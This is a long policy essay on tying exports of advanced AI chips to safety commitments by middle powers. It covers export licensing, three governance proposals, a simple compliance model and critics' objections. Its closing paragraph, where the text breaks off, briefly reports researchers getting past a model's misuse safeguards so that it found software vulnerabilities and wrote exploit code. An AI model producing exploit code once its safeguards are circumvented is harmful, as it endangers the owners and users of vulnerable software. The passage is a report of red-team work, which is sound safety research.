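# Whether tying access to AI chips to safety commitments can shape AI development in middle powers

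## Compute, middle powers and conditional supply

Most states that want to train or run advanced AI have to import the chips, and the few countries that control the supply can attach conditions to it. Some writers on AI governance think these conditions should concern safety. A government that wants 100,000 advanced chips for a national data centre might, for example, have to promise to test powerful models for dangerous abilities or to set up a regulator. Under this arrangement, called conditional access, supply continues only while the recipient keeps its commitments. Delivered chips are hard to take back, so the supplier's leverage is mostly its ability to withhold the next shipment. Whether such commitments would change how the recipient develops AI is a separate question.

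The figure of 100,000 is realistic. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "Diffusion Rule", which the US government never enforced. It would have capped most countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027 and doubled the cap for states that reached an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Some buyers want far more. A May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) provided for imports of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

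### What the chips do and where they come from

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. The common types are graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). One chip does little by itself, so operators install thousands of them in a data centre, a building with the electricity, cooling and fast networking that let the chips work together. Compute is the usual word for the resulting computing power.

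A developer trains a model by feeding it large amounts of text or other data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For the largest models, this takes many linked chips for weeks or months. Running a trained model to respond to users' requests also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. The same chips can generally do both jobs, so a country might buy 100,000 chips and train no significant models on them. It might only run models that American or Chinese companies have already trained, for its ministries, banks and hospitals. A promise about how its own developers train models, made in exchange for the chips, would then cover very little of what the chips are used for.

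The value of a given stock of chips also changes over time. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months during the deep learning era. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves every eight months as developers find more efficient methods. If both rates held for two years, the largest training runs would grow sixteenfold, while reproducing today's abilities would take an eighth of the original compute. A state with a fixed stock of chips would fall well behind the leaders but could still train models that were previously beyond it, so the widening gap should not much reassure a supplier worried about one particular dangerous ability.

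Governments that want to influence AI development abroad tend to use chips, because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain and the other inputs are harder to control. As an example of know-how spreading despite US export controls, CNAS cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched its performance.

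No single country controls all of that chain. American companies, led by Nvidia, do most AI chip design, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, treats this concentration as the reason inspectors could hope to track chips at all. Even chips made in the United States depend on Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that when TSMC makes a processor for Nvidia's Blackwell line in Arizona, it sends the silicon some 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory,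 and that the memory comes from factories in South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. The Asian factories in turn need foreign equipment and materials, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out. "The supplier" can therefore mean the United States acting alone, or several states that would first have to agree with one another.

### Which states are middle powers

The term "middle power" is older than AI, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on what it means. Some define it by wealth and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how a state's diplomats describe their country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute and defines an AI middle power more narrowly, as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of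 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still affects how companies deploy those models.

Schwab and colleagues prefer this definition of middle powers to an earlier one, which covered the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, because defining them by wealth leaves out countries that matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. The newer definition also has awkward cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, and the two countries count as middle powers only because those models fall below a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Schwab and colleagues take that threshold from a Californian law.

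For questions of chip supply, imports are a better test of whether a state is a middle power. In this sense, a middle power is a state with real AI ambitions that is neither the United States nor China and imports most of its advanced chips. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE qualify. South Korea also qualifies because, although it makes much of the world's AI memory, it buys most of its AI processors abroad. The definition doesn't measure bargaining power, and South Korea plainly has a kind that Brazil lacks.

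### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues the licences for AI chips. An exporter first finds the chip on a control list, then considers where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If these factors trigger a licence requirement, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with its own terms. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS, and officials may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Officials can require commitments at this last step, but governments also negotiate them directly with each other and write them into the terms of an exception.

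US export rules take account of destination through country groups, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A consists largely of members of supplier groups, in which exporting states agree on common rules for selling sensitive technology. Countries in one of its columns, A:5, get the most favourable treatment on licence exceptions, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains. Group B is a long general list. Group D covers countries that raise specific concerns, with columns for national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, and a fifth, D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group E holds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A country can be in more than one group. For example, India is in A and B, Pakistan is in B and D, and Israel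 is in A, B and D.

Countries can also move between groups, so a better grouping can serve as a reward. In July 2026 BIS took the UAE out of two columns of group D and put it in A:5. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) says this was "in recognition of the UAE's commitment to implementing effective export controls". BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for UAE government agencies and companies on an approved list.

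A company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, needs a US licence for advanced chips even if its data centre is in a third country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

US export rules can apply to a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. The rules cover exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with controlled American technology or software, under the foreign direct product rule. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law-firm alert on the 2023 chip rules, describes this rule. Its version for advanced computing now applies to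 destinations worldwide, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The foreign direct product rule is the main reason Washington can set terms for chips made abroad.

For a long time, export controls did not cover renting out computing power. BIS concluded in 2009 that a company which lets foreigners use its computers over a network is not exporting anything, and it held that view until a rule of November 2026 narrowed it for large data centres with Chinese customers, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

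### Four kinds of condition

Suppliers can attach quite different conditions to AI chips, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them. The simplest condition is that the chips stay with the user and in the place that the licence allows. Passing on the chips or access to them is diversion. It can be physical, as when a reseller ships servers onward, or remote, as when a data centre rents computing time to a customer whom the supplier would have refused. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), targets both. BIS now requires a licence for most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, and it expects data centres to find out who owns or controls their customers.

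A use restriction limits what a buyer may do with chips, even if the chips stay where they are supposed to be. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Diffusion Rule would have let some foreign companies import more chips if they gave assurances that they would not use them to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. Other goods face similar restrictions. Until its promotion in 2026, for example, the UAE faced extra US controls on items meant for missiles or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more.

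A buyer that keeps both of those promises can still have its chips or models stolen. Suppliers therefore also ask buyers to protect the chips, and sometimes the models, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, if certain conditions were met (Federal Register, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions include physical security for the chips at the buyer's premises and procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Those procedures also guard against diversion, so the categories partly overlap.

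Commitments to safe development practice concern the AI itself. Developers might promise, for instance, to test models for dangerous abilities or to report serious incidents to an authority that can act on the reports. The chip trade offers few clear examples of such commitments. Perhaps the nearest early one is the deal with G42, an Emirati technology company, which sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Microsoft and the Biden administration held that the deal had also encouraged the UAE to adopt practices necessary for responsible AI development. Outsiders could easily check the break with Huawei and the sale of the stakes, but the responsible practices are vaguer, and the favourable account of them comes from parties to the deal.

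The word "safety" in official descriptions does not reliably indicate such conditions. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the aim of the Diffusion Rule as access for those who would accept "certain safety and security mitigations". Yet the commitments that Carnegie lists for foreign companies are physical security, cybersecurity and the assurances on human rights, and do not include testing models.

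Bans on diversion and on certain uses mostly require a state to refrain from those activities, or to make its companies refrain. Protection takes more effort, but a data-centre operator can buy the guards, access logs and secure networks it needs, and the work is confined to its own site. Safe development practice requires the state to pass a law and set up an office with staff who understand advanced models and the power to act on what they find. A chip buyer cannot create these by signing a contract, however much it wants the chips.

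Few middle powers have so far built institutions that can evaluate AI models and act on the results. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, and looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the European Union they found no jurisdiction that places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the bodies that carry out evaluations lacked the power to act on the results. In most of these jurisdictions, a supplier that asked for safety commitments today would be asking for an institution that does not yet exist. Outside pressure could therefore make a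 considerable difference, but a government in a hurry for chips might create the institution and leave it weak.

Advocates of conditional access want suppliers to use their control over chips to obtain safety commitments. CNAS instead argues that the United States should supply partners widely, with security safeguards, while reserving the most advanced training for itself and its closest allies. Opponents of strict terms, prominently Nvidia and Oracle in the dispute over the Diffusion Rule, argue that such terms drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Some recipient governments may also see the terms as simple coercion.

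## The case for making chip imports depend on safety rules

The case for conditional access starts from the fact that an AI model from one country can harm people in another. A government that regulates its own AI companies strictly gets little protection if a company elsewhere releases a model that helps users make biological weapons. Strict rules may also cost it business. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns of a race to the bottom, in which competing states weaken their rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers the danger that a country could set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

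Other governments cannot legislate for a compute haven, but they may be able to withhold something it needs, most obviously advanced chips. Three proposals develop this idea in some detail. Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions and restrict trade with uncertified ones. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would combine safety rules with aid and export controls. Belfield would back an international inspection agency with a treaty on chip exports, the Secure Chips Agreement. Most plans for governing AI internationally do not restrict chip exports. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight others, and only three of them include export controls on AI chips.

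### How the three designs would work

Under the certification scheme, a group of states would found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum standards with national regulators. The IAIO would certify states rather than companies. To pass, a state would need to have put the standards into law and have a regulator that could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues borrow this approach from the bodies that audit how states oversee aviation, shipping and finance.

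They also outline the laws a state might have to pass. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold for frontier models. They would have to tell the regulator in advance about the data, the training procedure and the hardware. Companies that train large models would need a separate licence of their own, and so would operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These operators would have to account for every advanced chip they bought, turn away unlicensed AI companies and report customers who train frontier models. A national data centre with 100,000 chips would be far above the 1,000-chip threshold, so its operator would have these duties even if nobody trained a model there.

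Participating states would enforce certification through their trade laws. The main penalty would be a ban on importing products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. States could also refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, would have a lot to lose from an import ban, but only a chip ban would put pressure on a government that wanted chips just to run models for its own ministries and hospitals.

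Trager and colleagues also try to solve an old problem with sanctions, which is that a government loses trade and goodwill when it punishes another state, so each would rather leave the job to others. They propose making the trade restrictions part of the standard, so that a state that kept selling chips to an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. States would then have to organise collectively to avoid enforcing the rules. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and that their trade rules would give other states a reason to join.

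Some evidence supports tying standards to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The same study concluded that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, so these treaties are being compared with a low baseline. States may also put trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

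O'Keefe's framework, Chips for Peace, starts with domestic regulation. Member states would require any frontier system developed or deployed on their territory to meet common standards aimed only at global catastrophes. Each model would be tested for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Each state could treat a model with none of these capabilities as it liked, while clear rules would determine whether and how a company could deploy a model that had any. Because the standards cover deployment as well as development, they would apply in a country that trains no models but runs American ones.

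The second commitment is to share the benefits of AI. States that stand to gain most would pay for programmes to help the others, especially in the Global South. O'Keefe's examples include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, data-centre capacity for running them, and cash. He wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to offer. The third commitment is nonproliferation. Members would try to keep non-members from building or acquiring high-risk systems. They would use export controls on chips, perhaps extended to cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models, and would require developers to protect those weights from theft.

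Each commitment is meant to make the others easier to keep. Aid compensates a state for the cost of regulating its companies, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting the states that regulate. In the interview *Cullen O’Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe said it struck him as unrealistic, and in some sense immoral, to expect the United States to impose its will without offering other countries an incentive.

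An intergovernmental body would publish the standards, and members would write them into their own laws. Experts from that body would inspect or evaluate each member, and members would also evaluate one another. O'Keefe expects powerful members to use intelligence and diplomacy as well. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

Belfield's design relies most directly on chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They could resume sales if the country later complied. In Belfield's fullest version, a compliant state would make developers submit a risk assessment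 before their largest training runs, protect their models from theft, and let independent testers examine each model before release. The state would also audit large data centres for unreported training runs.

The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

1. Exporting states set up a registry that records who owns each advanced chip, from factory to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
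2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that if a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors check suppliers and data centres at random.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips. Some could reveal a chip's location or make it stop working unless the supplier keeps renewing its permission.
4. Exporters withhold large quantities of chips from states that do not take part in the IAIA.

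Only the fourth phase concerns how the buyer regulates AI. The first three help suppliers prevent diversion, and the United States has reasons to want them anyway. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because governments can strengthen their controls now and decide later whether to use them for safety. But they could also stop after the third phase. The US chip rule of November 2026 stays within the scope of the first three phases, since the main changes Morrison Foerster lists for chip exports concern diversion and remote access by Chinese companies.

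Belfield's rules might require little of a middle power. They would apply to training runs of around 10^26 operations, a level that Mistral and Cohere have not reached, so a government could pass the law and have no domestic developer to apply it to. The law would still have some value, mainly as a promise not to let foreign developers use the country to avoid rules elsewhere.

The table compares the three designs.

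| | Jurisdictional certification | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The IAIO, with national regulators and companies | Member states, by negotiation | The IAIA, building on national AI safety institutes and summits |
| Who inspects | The IAIO audits the state; the state monitors its companies | Experts from the central body, and other members | National regulators and the IAIA, which monitors companies and data centres |
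| What a compliant state gains | Access to members' markets, possibly chips, and help with regulation | Frontier chips and software, and aid | Large imports of advanced chips, and help with research and skills |
| What a failing state loses | Markets for its AI products, and possibly chips | Membership, and with it frontier chips and software | Large imports of advanced chips |

Trager and colleagues chose to audit states rather than companies partly to protect trade secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety would probably learn how it builds its models, and the developer's government would object. Most middle powers have few such secrets, so direct inspection might suit them better. Under the scheme, a state could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which would cost less than building a national agency. That could help the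 many middle powers whose evaluators lack staff or powers, although the state would still have to punish offenders itself.

### Why proponents think chips suit this purpose

Proponents focus on chips because few companies make them. According to Belfield, each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. An agreement among five governments (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) could therefore cover most of the market.

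The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on the same fact in pursuing a much stricter aim, halting the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could restrain outsiders even if some countries did not join. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for keeping advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries. A small group can agree more easily, but each member can do more damage by leaving. South Korea would help enforce the terms as a maker of memory chips and have to meet them as a buyer of processors.

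Suppliers could also keep the controls narrow. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Withholding only those AI chips would not affect trade in phones, cars or ordinary computers.

Belfield's most important claim is that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile". A country could store large numbers of them, but newer generations would make them uncompetitive within years or even months. Developers that want to stay at the frontier therefore have to keep buying, and the supplier can refuse each new sale. If chips stayed competitive indefinitely, a state could promise to follow safety rules, take one very large delivery and then ignore the rules.

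This argument is sound for a state that wants to compete with the leading developers. It is weaker for one that wants to run existing models in its public services, because older chips can still do that job after better ones appear. Suppliers would therefore have the most leverage over the most ambitious buyers. That may suit proponents, who worry mainly about frontier development, but it gives them less influence over how other countries use AI.

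If suppliers have this much power, they could also refuse to sell. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives a reason to offer terms instead. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes mainly about restrictions on freely downloadable models, but his argument covers chips too. He argues that when suppliers restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled hardware, offshore providers and informal channels, where there is little oversight. Monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more of this activity where auditors can see it.

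The other reason is political. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) expects most states to reject binding rules on extreme AI risks if the countries that have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He would put safety obligations and access into a single agreement. He also wants the access to be funded and early, because many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers failed to keep a similar promise.

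A supplier could attach the condition to the chip itself, so that it doesn't depend on the buyer's government. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, builds on a US licence exception that let each company in many countries import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year. Burga would cut the limit to 200 in less trusted countries, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features, such as a way to verify their location. The chipmaker, which has the engineers, would do the work, and the buyer's country would not need an AI regulator. But the proposal would not give that country a regulator, and secure chips could still run untested models.

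### What the authors concede

All three proposals depend on frontier AI needing a great deal of compute. Belfield, who says this most plainly, assumes that developers will keep improving their models mainly by using more chips, and he expected in 2024 that a training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of them. His scenarios would be "much less motivating" if that trend failed, algorithms improved significantly, or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Algorithms have kept improving quickly, which steadily lowers the number of chips a latecomer needs.

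Nobody yet knows how well inspectors could verify compliance. O'Keefe says he does not know whether monitoring and enforcement are possible at an acceptable cost, or how well the proposed hardware checks would withstand a determined adversary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes Belfield's plan among those that depend on technical mechanisms not ready for this use. Belfield expects inspections to take a long time to set up, and notes that states settled the IAEA's model inspection agreement thirteen years after the agency was founded.

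The suppliers might also stop cooperating. If one important market left the certification scheme, others could follow, and Trager and colleagues say the agreement might not survive. They also think the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. O'Keefe worries that governments will be lenient with their own leading companies, or will develop frontier AI themselves and then decline to regulate it. He also says an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined. In the interview, he described the allied lead as substantial but would not call it extremely stable, because Chinese companies had already surprised observers by making advanced chips with older machines.

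Any system of controls also gives people a reason to smuggle. Belfield accepts this, but argued in 2024 that most assessments found little diversion. Gomes reports that a single network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At Burga's price of about $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 chips. One such network could not supply a frontier developer, but it could help a middle power build a modest cluster.

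Belfield and O'Keefe recognize that many states will resent the arrangement. Belfield expects critics to call it arrogant and to say, as they do of the nuclear treaty, that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as importers that could object to the limits. When an interviewer raised the charge of neocolonialism, O'Keefe said he took it very seriously. He answered that AI catastrophes would fall on the whole world, including countries that had gained little from the technology, so leaving things as they are would also be unjust. He thinks generous aid makes the restrictions defensible. His defense therefore depends on the least developed part of his plan, since he says we are far from knowing what a fair scheme for sharing benefits would look like.

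### When a state would accept the terms and keep them

An importing state has two decisions to make: whether to accept the supplier's terms, and whether to keep to them afterwards. A simple model separates the two. Let V be the value to the state of access to the chips. Let O be the value of its outside option, which is the best it can do without the supplier by buying elsewhere, renting, smuggling or building its own. Let C be the cost of complying with the safety commitments. A state that accepts and complies gets V − C, so it accepts if

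V − C > O.

Once supply has begun, the state can save C by breaking its word. Let d be the chance that someone detects the breach, and s the chance that the supplier then punishes it by cutting off the chips. A cheating state keeps the full V unless both of these things happen, in which case it falls back to O. On average it gets V − d × s × (V − O). Complying gives a better result if

C < d × s × (V − O).

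The numbers in the following table are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's position.

| Case | V | O | C | d | s | V − C | d × s × (V − O) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9 | 1.2 | Accepts and complies |
| Better outside option | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.6 | Accepts and cheats |
| Supplier punishes less often | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.6 | Accepts and cheats |
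| Outside option almost as good | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.15 | Refuses |

The second condition is harder to meet than the first, because a cheating state may escape detection or punishment. In the starting case, the state would accept any terms that cost it less than 4 but would honour them only if they cost less than 1.2. Between those figures, it would sign but not comply. With the other numbers fixed, the state stops complying when its outside option rises from 6 to about 6.7, but it keeps accepting the terms until the outside option reaches 9. A supplier that only counted signatories would therefore discover the problem far too late.

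The proposals are meant to change different terms in the second condition. The IAIO's monitoring service would lower C. Belfield's registry and audits would raise d, at least for diverted chips and hidden training runs. Making enforcement a condition of certification should raise s. Trager and colleagues also want exporters to adopt a "no undercut" policy, as existing supplier groups do, so that a state refused by one exporter cannot buy from another, which would lower O.

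O'Keefe's aid would raise V, but it would encourage compliance only if the supplier could withdraw it. He recognises that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. Once a state has aid that it can keep, the aid adds as much to O as to V, so the gap between them and the temptation to cheat stay the same. Such aid can attract more signatories, but it doesn't make them more likely to comply. Stauffacher wants to offer countries openly released models, which have this drawback because a government can keep using a model it has downloaded whatever it does about safety.

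The chance of detecting a violation, d, depends on what the state has promised. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 class, but may miss smaller ones. Detection gets harder as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls. These methods only look for hardware. To find out whether a regulator really tests models and acts on the results, an inspector would have to study the regulator, and could easily mistake a well-written procedure for one that works.

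The model treats s as independent of O, but a supplier that fears losing a customer to a rival will be slower to punish. A better outside option would then weaken compliance by making the penalty both smaller and less likely. The model also assumes that the penalty takes effect at once, but chips that have already arrived keep working after a cut-off, so a state that has just received a large shipment has less to lose than V − O.

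It also assumes that a state that behaves well keeps its supply. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of losing its chips for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, whatever it does about safety. The expected penalty for cheating in the starting case then falls from 1.2 to 0.96, which is less than the cost of complying, so the state cheats. A supplier that wants its safety conditions to work therefore has to limit its use of chips as leverage for other purposes.

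C is hard to measure and may be zero or negative. A government may want to test AI models to protect its own citizens, and would then do so without any condition on chips. Another may find the tests inexpensive but the foreign inspectors humiliating, so that C is mostly political. Compliance is also usually a matter of degree. If a government set up a regulator with few staff and no power to stop a release, whether that breached the condition would depend on how precisely the supplier had written it.

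## The case against, from exporters and from importing states

Some critics in exporting countries think that attaching safety conditions to chip sales would drive customers away. Others think foreign safety commitments are too weak a safeguard to justify the sales. Governments that import chips object that the supplier sets the terms and can change them.

Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, described the American side of this argument after dozens of interviews in the last months of the Biden administration. He called selling widely "diffusion", keeping the technology within a small club of allies "control", and trading access for concessions "leverage". Tying access to safety commitments is a narrow form of leverage. O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, then an analyst at RAND, wanted to use chip licences to obtain AI safety and security rules, mainly for the largest computing clusters.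 Other supporters of leverage would have asked for votes at the United Nations, access to military bases or better trade terms. Winter-Levy expected the incoming Trump administration to prefer concessions of this second kind.

By 2026 Washington was pursuing all three strategies at once. The Trump administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule and relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, while Congress was working on bills to tighten them (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). The State Department had drafted a letter asking partner countries for exclusive loyalty to an American supply-chain alliance. Dean Ball, whom Winter-Levy quoted in 2024 as a supporter of diffusion, now writes about the buyers' side. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own economies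 and governments.

### Lost sales and new rivals

Safety conditions make American chips less attractive, which leads some customers to look for other suppliers. Supporters of diffusion doubt that American firms' lead is secure enough to survive this. They usually cite commercial satellites, where US export controls may have helped foreign space industries grow at American expense. Winter-Levy also reports a comparison with Britain, whose restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for its own manufacturers.

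The worry with chips is that lost sales would lead foreign companies to build supply chains without American technology sooner. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign chipmaker can escape US jurisdiction only by designing American technology out. Stricter US demands on buyers make chips without that technology more attractive to them.

Negotiating conditions also takes time, and the first supplier into a market may keep it for years because cloud customers find it expensive to switch. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences to equip its partnership with G42, even after the Emirati company had reportedly dropped its Chinese investments and equipment. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government cited the delays as evidence that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. Saudi Arabia, which also faced limits on American chips, expanded its joint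 ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer.

Supporters of diffusion also argue that an exporter shapes AI abroad by making its technology the default, an argument that competes directly with the case for safety conditions. An article in the National Law Review argues that training a country's engineers and civil servants on American systems has effects that last for decades. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told a study group at the Belfer Center that the Global South's choice of models would decide the contest between the United States and China. India and the UAE had tentatively begun to take part in American-backed work on AI safety, and supporters of diffusion feared that they would stop if Washington restricted their access to chips.

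Proponents of conditional access reply that most buyers would never encounter the conditions, because O'Keefe and Heim's proposals tend to exclude small-scale AI computing. The satellite precedent is also imperfect, since few companies can make AI chips and Chinese producers could not meet domestic demand in 2024. The Saudi and Emirati examples involve restrictions and slow licensing, and a published standard that buyers could meet in advance would remove much of the delay.

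That answers the complaint about delay fairly well. It does less to reduce the incentive to design out American parts, because a buyer that finds the current conditions easy to meet still has to worry about future ones.

### Promises from states that are only partly aligned

Supporters of control would refuse many of the same sales for the opposite reason. They favor a club of countries that would include the United States' closest intelligence partners and allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE, which have closer ties to American adversaries and bargain with both sides.

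The best-known statement of this position is a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI to transform the balance of power within a few years. If he is right, a large data centre in the Gulf is a strategic asset on someone else's territory. The host government has physical access, so it could more easily steal model weights and research secrets. Winter-Levy notes that Saudi agents took sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015, even though they had to infiltrate a company on American soil. The host could also seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

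A supplier's threat to withhold future chips may be too small to prevent this. In the simple model of compliance, a state keeps its word only if the cost of doing so, C, is less than the expected penalty for cheating, d × s × (V − O). Theft or seizure adds a prize, G, which the state keeps even after the supplier cuts it off. The condition becomes

C + G < d × s × (V − O).

With the model's starting values, C is 1 and the expected penalty is 1.2, so any prize worth more than 0.2 makes cheating worthwhile. Even if detection and punishment were both certain, the penalty would be only 4, which a government would accept if it believed the stolen AI model would decide its place in the world.

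Supporters of control also worry about the number of competitors. The United States and China already have reasons to cut corners on testing to stay ahead of each other. Each new state with enough compute to compete adds to this pressure and makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. A supplier that sells very large clusters in exchange for a promise to test models carefully could thus create another developer under competitive pressure to break that promise.

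Proponents reply that a data centre running only publicly downloadable models holds no secret weights, so G is close to zero. They add that conditions on access can keep unreleased models out of riskier places, and that needing newer chips gives the host a reason to stay on good terms with the exporter. They also doubt that refusing to sell chips works for long. Chatham House argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and Gomes expects buyers who are turned away to end up where nobody can inspect them.

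The objection is therefore strong against selling the means to train frontier models but weak against selling the means to run existing ones. Its strength also depends heavily on timing. Even a short lead is worth a lot of lost business if decisive breakthroughs are a year or two away, but refusing sales achieves little if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did.

### The order of June 2026

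Importing governments had long worried that Washington could cut them off from AI, and in June 2026 it did. The cutoff applied to models, which users reach over a network and the supplier could withdraw in an evening.

On 9 June Anthropic, an American developer, released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

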